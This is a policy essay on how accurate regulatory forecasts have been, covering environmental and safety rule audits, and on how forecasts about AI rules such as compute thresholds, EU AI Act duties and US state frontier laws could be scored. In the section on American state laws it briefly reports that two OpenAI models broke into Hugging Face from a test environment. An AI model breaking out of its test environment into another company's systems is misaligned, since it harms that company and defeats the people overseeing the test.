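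Other changes have extended some requirements and relaxed others. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extended the review to agencies that had been outside it, including the Federal Trade Commission. In October 2025 OMB made rules easier to repeal than to write. The National Law Review reports that officials will presume deregulatory actions exempt from certain consultation and analysis duties under other orders, such as those on federalism and tribal consultation. In its list *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), OIRA, the OMB office that reviews rules, still sorts them by whether they will have an effect of $100 million a year on the economy. In November 2026 two analysts at the Tax Law Center asked for another exception, for rules about taxes and benefits. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from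 White House Mandates*, summarises their argument that the analysis gives no useful guidance on many of these rules.

Europe has similar systems with more formal outside scrutiny. The European Commission set up its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015 to examine draft assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal, and its Better Regulation rules call for evaluating an existing law before revising it. Britain created the Regulatory Policy Committee in 2009 to give an independent opinion on departments' estimates. Since 2015, British law has also normally required ministers to include a review clause in regulations that affect business, with the first review due within five years. In the United States, every president since Carter has urged agencies to review old rules, but *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) found that these reviews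 rarely recalculated the costs and benefits. Outside researchers have therefore done most of the checking.

### What the audits found

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both a detailed official cost forecast and a detailed later study. Several experts named rules that they believed had proved cheap or expensive but that had no such study. The search found 25 rules, of which 18 were federal rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety agency OSHA, four were from California, and three were from other countries. A forecast counted as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's error range or within 25% of the forecast. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for two and about right for five, and the evidence on the other six was too thin to judge. (The six underestimates reported in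 the paper's abstract are for cost per unit of pollution.) The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules, with forecasts that were too high for 14 and too low for three.

Rules tend to cost less than officials expect, but this is not clearly good news for supporters of regulation. For the EPA and OSHA rules, total costs came in below forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected, according to the working paper. Forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. An opponent who predicted heavy costs and a supporter who predicted large benefits could both have been wrong about the same rule.

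OMB's 2005 report compared forecast and actual benefits and costs for 47 rules. Agencies had overestimated benefits for 19 rules and underestimated them for two, while their errors on costs were more balanced. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22 rules, too low for 14 and accurate for 11. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) makes 34 comparisons of forecast and result, using nine new case studies that the research institute Resources for the Future commissioned after the OMB report.

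| Audit | What the agency forecast | Forecasts judged | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (25-rule version) | Total cost | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| | Size of the reduction in pollution or risk | 23 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| OMB | Cost | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| | Benefits | 39 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | Cost | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| | Benefits or effectiveness | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

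In every row, fewer than half of the forecasts were about right. The rows overlap because OMB took nine of its 47 rules from the earlier audit. Morgenstern's counts also rest on fewer rules than they appear to. Four of the ten cost overestimates and four of the six accurate benefit forecasts come from a single federal loan programme for water treatment, which the researchers examined in four states. Morgenstern calls the tendency to overestimate slight and warns that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical inference.

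A forecast of total cost can also be accurate by luck, when errors for different industries offset each other. Officials in Ontario expected a scheme for monitoring industrial waste water to cost 43.6 million Canadian dollars, and it cost 50.9 million. The 1999 audit counts that forecast as accurate, but the forecast for metal mining was about 248% too high, and electric power companies spent nearly twice what officials had predicted.

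The audits provide only weak evidence that scrutiny improves forecasts. In the 1999 study, total cost forecasts were too high for all five federal rules issued before central review began in 1981. Of the eleven later forecasts that could be judged, five were too high, two were too low and four were accurate. But five early rules are a small sample, and forecasts of cost per unit did not clearly improve.

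### Whether the forecasts are biased

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), David Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argued against marking down official cost forecasts on the assumption that they are usually too high. He reviewed ten surveys, all of which found more overestimates than underestimates, and showed that unbiased forecasts could produce the same pattern.

One problem is that counting overestimates can make unbiased forecasts look biased. The total cost of a rule is roughly the number of firms affected multiplied by the cost per firm. When both numbers are uncertain, most possible totals are modest and a few are very large. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the total will be below its average about 60% of the time. A forecaster who always states the average will therefore overestimate the cost of about 60%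 of rules and greatly underestimate a few. This skew doesn't fully explain the published audit, however. Among rules whose estimates missed, it would produce a split as uneven as 14 overestimates to 3 underestimates only about one time in twenty.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also make unbiased forecasts look too high. Simpson imagines a rule that is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the right forecast is 100. The ratio is 2 if the cost turns out to be 50 and two-thirds if it is 150, which gives an average of 1⅓. An auditor would therefore report that the agency exaggerates costs by a third, although its forecast was right on average. The distortion is worse when actual costs are near zero, because the ratio becomes huge.

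Simpson proposed a different test. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted to forecast and actual costs should pass through zero and have a slope of one. For 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, the fitted line had an intercept of −0.09 and a slope of 0.95, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.08. These results are consistent with no bias, but also with a slope from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the test could easily miss a bias of 10%. Few studies report total costs in usable numbers, so the sample is small and includes only one EPA rule.

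Simpson considers inaccuracy the more important finding. In his sample, the ratio of forecast to actual cost ran from 0.207 to 11.2, so one rule cost nearly five times its forecast and another about an eleventh. Trained staff made these forecasts about familiar industries, so a forecaster who gives a narrow range for the cost of an AI licensing system claims more precision than they achieved.

Better data appear to make forecasts more accurate. Simpson describes a Dutch comparison of eight environmental rules in which five cost forecasts were too high, but only one by as much as a factor of two. The total forecast of just over €12 billion was 13% above the actual cost. The researchers credited this accuracy to the good statistics available in the Netherlands. In a British audit of eight rules, five forecasts were too high, two were too low and one was about right. In a study of five European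 Union directives, four forecasts were at least double the later cost.

Industry forecasts are worse. Simpson cites an analysis by Hart Hodges of twelve environmental and safety rules, which found that industry had overestimated the cost of all twelve, and that its estimates were more than double the actual cost for eleven. For California's low-emission car standard, the state's air regulator predicted an extra cost of $170 per car in 1990 and had cut that to $114 by 1994, while industry was predicting $788. The regulator's own survey in 1998 put the actual cost at $83.

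### Sulphur dioxide

The most famous exaggerated forecast concerns the American programme against acid rain. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 limited the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and gave them tradable one-ton permits. Before the law passed, some industry estimates put the cost at up to $1,500 a ton. Permits traded at about $75 in 1997 and about $150 when Harrington and colleagues wrote in early 1999. Supporters of regulation cite the gap as proof that regulation always costs less than expected.

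The tenfold gap compares the highest industry forecast with a market price. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought the fair comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125, a twofold error. A permit price also measures the cost of removing the last ton, not the cost of the whole programme. The most influential study during the congressional debate predicted that the first phase would cost $450 million to $860 million a year. Two later studies put the actual cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million, both within that range. The same programme can therefore illustrate a tenfold error, a twofold error or an accurate forecast, depending on whose forecast and which cost is used. Resolution criteria written in 1990 would have settled which comparison to make.

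Permits were cheap partly because the technology improved. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gas, took out about 95% of it, while forecasters had assumed 80% to 85%. Engineers also found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, while the estimates had allowed for 5%. But about two million tons of the fall in emissions, which nobody had included in the baseline, would have happened without the law, largely because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states.

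One of the studies in Morgenstern's project found that permit trading unexpectedly raised health damage in 2002 by several billion dollars, compared with a version of the programme in which each plant kept its own permits. Trading had moved emissions from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the more crowded east. The study also found that almost a quarter of generating units had not chosen the cheapest way to comply, which it attributed to state politics and institutions.

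### The egg rule

The Food and Drug Administration required egg farmers to take precautions against *Salmonella* Enteritidis, a strain that spreads almost entirely through eggs. The economist Randall Lutter, whose study is also part of Morgenstern's project, tested whether the rule reduced illness. Lutter used the difference-in-differences method and data from a national register of food-borne illness to compare this strain with others that are common in poultry but not in eggs. General risks such as careless cooking affect all of these strains, but the rule should affect only the egg strain. Lutter could not reject the possibility that the rule had no effect.

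Noisy data can hide a real but modest improvement, so that result does not prove that the rule failed. The useful test of the forecast would be whether the data also rule out the improvement that officials promised. That test requires an agency to state the promised effect as a change in something people already count, and to work out beforehand how many cases it would take to detect that change.

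When regulators choose a measurable outcome, the results can be quite precise. Another pair of researchers in the project studied EPA limits on pollution from pulp and paper mills, using mills outside the rule as the comparison group. Chloroform emissions fell by almost exactly the predicted amount. Emissions of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half of what the EPA had forecast, and soot and dust did not fall significantly. A single verdict on the whole assessment would have hidden these differences in accuracy.

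### Why the forecasts missed

The most popular explanation for overestimated costs is innovation. Regulators usually estimate a rule's cost by assuming companies will use existing equipment, and companies then find something cheaper. In the classic case, OSHA's consultant expected a limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical that causes liver cancer, to cost $1 billion, but a later government study found that industry had spent $228 million to $278 million. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a new process for making plastic with much lower exposures. Officials also once expected a limit on a pesticide residue in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers made simple changes and only three cows died.

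The EPA could have foreseen some of these improvements. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and found that the agency had given too little weight to innovation in six of them. The EPA's analysis of its rule on arsenic in drinking water left out an iron-based filter because it was still at the pilot stage, but many water systems later used it. The law often requires the agency to name a proven technology, and its economists then estimate the cost of that technology even if a cheaper one is in development.

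Rules can also assume innovation that does not arrive in time, as a federal renewable fuel mandate did when it counted on rapid progress in advanced biofuels. The price of the credits that fuel companies needed for compliance exceeded the EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in 2013 and again in 2014, until the agency moved to relax the targets. Researchers who studied the mandate blamed reliance on a single best estimate and recommended testing several scenarios. Their advice also suits AI rules that assume future tools, such as reliable outside audits or hardware that can verify how much computing power a developer has used.

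Wrong baselines are a more common cause of error in the studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, affecting eight of the 13 rules. The EPA expected petrol to cost almost twice as much as ethanol by 2022, which made the fuel mandate's switch to ethanol look like a saving, but the two prices stayed close together. OSHA forecast that controlling dust in the cotton industry would cost $280 million a year. The actual figure was about $83 million, partly because foreign competition had pushed mills to modernise anyway. An assessment of an AI law would overstate both its costs and its benefits if it credited the law with changes that companies would have made without it.

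Firms also respond in ways that engineering models do not include. For ten of the 13 rules, firms complied differently than the EPA expected. Some paper mills made less bleached paper and so avoided installing equipment to clean up after bleaching. The EPA expected railway companies to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new emission standard, but they rebuilt only 6%, perhaps to put off the expense.

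Some rules cost less than forecast partly because companies did not fully comply. OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million on cutting fumes from coke ovens. They spent $5 million to $7 million, and incomplete compliance was a major reason. Harrington and Morgenstern cite later research that found OSHA must assume full compliance in its assessments and seriously overestimated the benefits of recent rules. A forecast of a law's effect needs to include an estimate of how many companies will comply, because otherwise it applies only if they all do.

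The rulemaking process also leads agencies to overestimate costs. Agencies often propose a strict rule, soften it after complaints, and fail to update the cost estimate. EPA staff who write limits on industrial wastewater deliberately estimate the highest likely cost, because an estimate that is too low could expose the rule to a legal challenge. If an agency's figure is far too low, the industry protests and the agency revises it, but nobody has much reason to protest when the figure is too high.

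Public works show the opposite pattern, which suggests that incentives matter. Government agencies and their contractors both want a project to go ahead, so neither has a reason to point out that a cost estimate is too low. In a study of eight American cities, local officials had grossly overestimated how many people would use new railways and underestimated the construction costs. By contrast, opponents of EPA and OSHA rules were checking the agencies' estimates, and Harrington and colleagues found no evidence that the agencies systematically understated costs to win approval. Forecasts of AI policy would benefit from similar scrutiny, as long as it also challenges estimates that are too high.

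An inaccurate assessment can still improve a rule. Harrington and Morgenstern describe how the analysis for removing lead from petrol found that lower blood pressure was by far the largest benefit, and led the EPA to tighten the limit. In twelve case studies of EPA rules, every author thought that the analysis had reduced costs, and five thought it had also increased benefits. But most of them had worked on the rules or watched closely, and they admitted that it was hard to separate the influence of the analysis from everything else. Scott Farrow's statistical study of 69 proposed safety rules was less encouraging. The rules that OMB rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than those it let through, and that figure did not improve during the review. Only seven rules had been rejected, so the comparison is weak.

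### Which rules get checked

These audits cover only the rules that researchers chose to study. Researchers often study power plants because federal agencies publish detailed records on them. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern the sulphur dioxide programme. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 audit used permits, fees or other economic incentives. Such rules are a tiny share of all regulation, and the audit's authors suspect that economists like to study them. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight, so the mix of cases may account for part of the general finding that rules cost less than forecast.

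Resources for the Future tried to avoid picking cases selectively by studying whole classes of rules, such as every limit on toxic air pollution under one section of the Clean Air Act. Missing data made that impossible, so the institute instead held competitions in which researchers proposed their own cases. Audits of past forecasts also miss rules that governments never adopted, so they leave out cases where an exaggerated cost estimate stopped a good rule. Agencies have little reason to fill these gaps, since a follow-up study costs money and may embarrass the people who made the forecast.

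The usual remedy is to plan the evaluation before the rule takes effect. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies decide, when they adopt a rule, which outcomes they will examine and what method and data they will use. Morgenstern adds a comparison group, a calculation of the sample needed to detect the effect, and a date for the study. The SMART Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of 2019, would have required agencies to make such plans for significant rules and to carry out the studies afterwards.

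## Forecasts made for compute thresholds, licensing and open-weight rules

Rules for frontier AI are very new, whereas economists can study decades of environmental rules. The European Union's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began in August 2025, and California passed its frontier law the following month. Few predictions about these rules can be checked yet, and most never included a number or a date. Tools for comparing proposals don't supply the missing forecasts. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score AI policies by how strongly they emphasise goals such as safety, civil rights or industrial policy, and deliberately don't assess whether the policies would work.

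Researchers have made proper forecasts of one effect, the number of models that a compute threshold will cover.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report to the US government above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the EU rule as in force and the American one as revoked. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶, but its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

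When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, only four known models were above 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 by April 2025 and forecasts the number at the end of each year to 2028. Kumar and Manning expected the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 and a 3.4-fold rate from a later analysis of chip supply, which they counted three times as heavily. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that, and divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the ranges below contain 90% of the results.

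| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year, while the last column hardly changes. This follows from how developers have divided their compute. Models ten times bigger have received about ten times as much compute in total, but each also uses ten times as much, so every tenfold band of model size contains about the same number of models, about 15 new ones a year in the forecast. The largest training run grows about fourfold a year, which adds 0.6 of a band between a fixed threshold and the frontier. About nine more models therefore cross the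 threshold each year than the year before. The medians follow this pattern closely, with 32 new models above 10²⁵ in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

A threshold that rose with the compute used to train the largest model would give regulators a steadier workload. It would also exempt older models, which makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the frontier rather than on what it can do.

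A month later, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the same date. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Epoch AI also gave a "conservative" figure of 10, in which investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building, and an "aggressive" figure of 80, in which spending on the largest cluster is on course to reach a trillion dollars by 2030. It attached no probability to either scenario, so nobody can score the range from 10 to 80 the way they can score Kumar and Manning's 90% range.

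Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. This is weak evidence, since they had fitted the method to data from those same years, and four of the twelve counts of models above fixed thresholds were zeros, which the method was almost certain to get right. 2024 was a fairer test because they had not used its data for fitting. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

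### Checking the counts

Epoch AI's detailed list, which runs to about mid-2025, names 33 models above 10²⁵, two of which it estimates exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that about two new models a month passed 10²⁵ during 2024. If that pace had continued after mid-2025, there would have been about 45 models at the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast, and there would be about 69 at the end of 2026, somewhat below the median but well inside the range. These totals are extrapolations, so they can't settle whether the forecasts are accurate.

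The count is uncertain. Epoch AI named 22 more models that it thought were probably below the line but couldn't rule out, so the true number in mid-2025 may have been anywhere from the low 30s to 55. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year was 32 to 64. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. For many others it worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute it knew. An overestimate of that size would put Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵, below the line. Epoch AI calculated 8.4 × 10²⁴ for Inflection-2.5 but included it because it outperformed an earlier model that the developer had reported at 10²⁵.

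Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems. Governments' existing threshold rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Two developments since the forecasts suggest that their growth assumptions may be too high. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than either. Stanford HAI counted fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's median scenario had assumed that the number would grow 18% a year. Some of that fall may disappear as late additions enter the database.

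The EU will eventually have a better source. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, under a clause given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A forecast that named this list in its resolution criteria would be resolved with official data, but it would differ from Kumar and Manning's forecast. They warn that their numbers include models that companies never offer in Europe and models released before the duties began, and leave out companies that modify someone else's model and may then have duties of their own.

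President Trump revoked the 2023 American order in January 2025. The next month xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10²⁶. On public estimates, the order's threshold therefore never covered a released model, although it may have applied to training runs in progress.

### Why coverage is easier to forecast than safety

A count depends on trends that researchers have tracked for years. It comes due on a known date and needs no comparison with a world that lacks the rule. The safety benefit depends on much more. As a rough guide,

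> disasters avoided = *N* × *p* × *r*

where *N* is the number of models covered, *p* is the average chance that a covered model would cause a disaster without the rule, and *r* is the share of that chance that the rule removes. Kumar and Manning's range for *N* at the end of 2026 runs from 51 to 119, a factor of 2.3. For *p* the nearest evidence is the 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed eightfold on the chance of human extinction from AI. No record exists from which to estimate *r*. Even a perfect forecast of coverage would remove only the smallest of the three uncertainties.

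The formula also leaves out every model below the line. *Beyond Training* describes how an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computation while answering, by reasoning for longer or choosing the best of many answers. None of the threshold rules it reviews attaches duties to that later computation. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, raises a similar concern about small models that gain worrying abilities through efficient training. A supporter of thresholds could, for example, forecast the share of serious AI incidents in the next two years that will involve a model above the line. If that share were half, the threshold would be missing much of the danger,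 however accurate the count.

The count can also show whether developers are avoiding the rule. Each tenfold band holds about the same number of models, so there should be roughly as many between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ as between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵. A cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it would suggest that companies were limiting their training runs to stay under it. Outsiders' estimates are wrong by a factor of two, which would hide this pattern, so only a regulator with access to the companies' records could test for it.

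### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published a forecast with its proposal for the Act in April 2021. The impact assessment estimated the cost of making a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, comply with the rules, and the share of AI systems that would be high-risk. Estimates from the industry side were far higher. The dispute resembles those over car emissions and sulphur dioxide, and a survey of providers could in principle settle it.

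The survey will have to wait because the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* compares the proposed text with the original. The final version moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nobody will have a full year of compliance costs for both groups before the second half of 2029, more than eight years after the forecast. The delay will have effects of its own, and its supporters should forecast those too. They could state how much money it will save companies and, though this is harder to estimate, how many more people faulty high-risk systems will harm in that time.

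The 2021 assessment doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI. Legislators added those duties to the original proposal during the negotiations, so the early figures on high-risk systems can't be used to estimate what they cost or achieve.

The law required member states to name a single point of contact for their market regulators by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission of theirs, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites. A legal deadline is a weak forecast because lawmakers don't say how likely they think compliance is, but forecasters can still use a missed deadline to judge how far to discount the next one.

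The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and to demand access to the models, on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of coverage imply that each member of that unit would have about two models to watch at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028, unless the unit grows or the Commission raises the threshold. The Commission can raise it, but the Act has no formula for doing so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

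Supporters of the Act also make larger claims. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued in autumn 2026 that innovation depends on trust and that innovation-friendly rules build that trust. Adam Thierer, an American critic of AI regulation, makes the opposite claim about US state laws in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, writing that "American innovation and opportunity will suffer" if these laws keep spreading. Neither claim includes a measure or a date.

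A critic's forecast that the AI Act would reduce Europe's output of notable AI models would be hard to confirm, because the number can't fall much further. Stanford HAI counted two from Europe in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. Virkkunen's claim about trust would be better tested by the share of European businesses that use AI, which Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, already surveys. In the United States, a simple comparison of years would mislead by making California's law look responsible for the fall in model releases. Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, including China.

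### American state laws

Because Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, nobody will be able to score forecasts of what the bill would do, but forecasts of what would happen without it can still be scored. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. If a supporter of SB 1047 had forecast in 2024 that, without the bill, a frontier model would break into another company's systems by the end of 2026, that forecast would have come true. A forecast that used the bill's own threshold of $500 million in damage would be much harder to settle, since somebody would have to estimate the damage from the break-in in dollars. Neither forecast would show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack.

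Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 came close to asking for forecasts. He objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A working group he convened reported in June 2025, and SB 53 follows its recommendations. The committee's staff described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a light touch. It relies mainly on transparency and requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage serious risks.

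Opponents of state laws did predict that companies would face a patchwork of conflicting duties, and events have begun to test that prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records this concern about New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The New York and California laws differed at first. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and by March 2026 the amendment had brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The condition of any forecast about the earlier version was therefore also not met. In June 2026 the Illinois legislature sent the governor a third law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring the other two. The three have nearly identical definitions, requirements and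 enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard.

The predicted patchwork of conflicting state rules has not appeared for frontier developers. Thierer's evidence for a patchwork covers AI-related bills of all kinds. More than 1,000 were under consideration across the country, almost a quarter of them in four states. Bills on chatbots or pricing may still produce conflicting rules for other companies. Critics who want to make the prediction testable should count laws in force that place incompatible requirements on the same company, instead of bills, most of which never pass.

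Only Illinois requires independent audits, but the other states aren't a useful comparison group, because a model audited for Illinois is the same model the developer offers elsewhere.

The laws may also change little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed state and international rules up to June 2026 and found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. A law that requires companies to publish safety frameworks has a small effect if they already publish them. Supporters who predict much greater safety and opponents who predict that developers will leave would both be wrong about such a law. The same applies at the federal level. A draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would make the three states' regime national, according to the GW Regulatory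 Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Since the largest developers already have to comply with the state versions, most of the draft's additional effect on them would come from audits, penalties or any other state rules it displaced.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but it doesn't provide a test of whether the law worked. A test would need an expected result to compare with, such as the number of serious incidents developers would report in the first year or the share of developers that would depart from their own frameworks. Illinois's audits could supply part of the data on departures.

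Opponents of Colorado's AI Act, a broader law that regulates AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, forecast that it would cause job losses. This forecast could have been tested, because statisticians measure employment every month and could have compared Colorado with neighbouring states. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that an executive order of December 2025, which threatened states with the loss of federal money, led several states, including Colorado, to narrow or roll back their laws. The forecast can no longer be tested because it describes a law that Colorado no longer has. The forecast may itself have helped persuade legislators to narrow the law.

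The effects of rules on particular uses of AI are much easier to check. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, from a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that Nevada and Illinois are endangering lives by in effect banning AI mental health care during a shortage of human therapists. Other states have no such ban, so a researcher could compare how waiting times for therapy or rates of self-harm changed in states with and without one. R Street could have stated how large a change it expected and by when, and supporters of the bans could have done the same for the harm they expected chatbots to do.

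### Licences and open weights

There is less to check for licensing than for any of these laws. The MONITOR Act is only a bill, and the existing federal arrangement began without published criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether a decision followed the government's criteria. Outsiders could still forecast how long models wait for approval, how many the government refuses, and how much American companies' competitive position weakens.

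The gap between open-weight and closed models is a useful measure of lost ground. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on its index of cyber abilities. Suppose a critic predicts that licensing would delay American releases by three months. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, the gap should shrink to three or four months, and Epoch AI would detect the change within a year or two. If the gap stayed at six or seven months, either the delay was shorter than the critic predicted, or open-weight developers depend on closed models to make progress and had slowed down too. A supporter of licensing can use the same measure to forecast a smaller loss.

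The same gap affects rules for open weights. Supporters of limits predict more misuse without them, because nobody can recall a model after people download it, and anyone with the weights can try to remove its safeguards. Opponents predict that limits would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave other users dependent on Chinese models.

The lag between frontier and open-weight models gives a date for testing predictions about misuse. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that frontier abilities would be freely available in less than a year. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, came out in June 2026. If the gap is six to seven months, an open-weight model should match it in December 2026 or January 2027. People who disagree about whether open weights will cause a wave of cybercrime can therefore forecast whether incidents will rise during 2027.

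Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and found no detectable increase after Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 is a closed model, whose developer could watch for abuse, so the finding is weak evidence about open weights, but it provides a baseline. A poll would need about 3,800 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% of adults, at the 5% significance level. Even then, it would miss attacks on companies that the public never notices. Supporters of limits who worry mainly about those attacks should name a different measure, such as insurance claims, before the open-weight model is released.

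Any forecast of the effects of an American limit on open weights has to account for Chinese models. The leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A limit that applied only to American developers would leave that model available, so the gap between open and closed models would barely change. Supporters who predict that such a limit would delay the spread of dangerous cyber abilities also have to predict that China will adopt a similar one, and should say how likely that is.

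That fact also weakens the opponents' case. If a Chinese company leads in open models before the United States has imposed any limit, its lead can't be evidence that a limit made users dependent on China. Opponents would have to forecast how much that dependence would grow under a limit, measured, for instance, by the Chinese share of downloads by American users, and compare it with the growth they expect without one.

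Forecasts about concentration also need a baseline. By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or about 44%. An opponent of limits could forecast that share for 2029 with and without the limits. The share of AI use that the largest companies control would measure power better, but it is harder to obtain.

### Where each forecast stands in December 2026

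| Rule | Forecast | Measure | Deadline | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ | Kumar and Manning: 77 models (51–119) | Epoch AI's database | End of 2026 | Yes, within months; the count for mid-2025 fits the forecast |
| 10²⁶ threshold (US order of 2023, California) | Kumar and Manning: 24 models (12–38); Epoch AI: about 30 | Epoch AI's database | End of 2026 | Yes, but the US order has gone |
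| EU high-risk rules | Commission: cost per system and share of systems; industry side: far higher costs | Survey of providers | None until the rules apply, in December 2027 and August 2028 | Not before 2029 |
| EU AI Act as a whole | Virkkunen: regulation builds the trust that innovation needs | None | None | No |
| State AI laws in general | Thierer: American innovation will suffer | None | None | No |
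| California's SB 1047 | Effects if enacted | $500 million of damage, among others | None | No, because of the veto |
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Opponents: a patchwork of conflicting duties | Differences between the laws | None | Yes; wrong so far for frontier developers |
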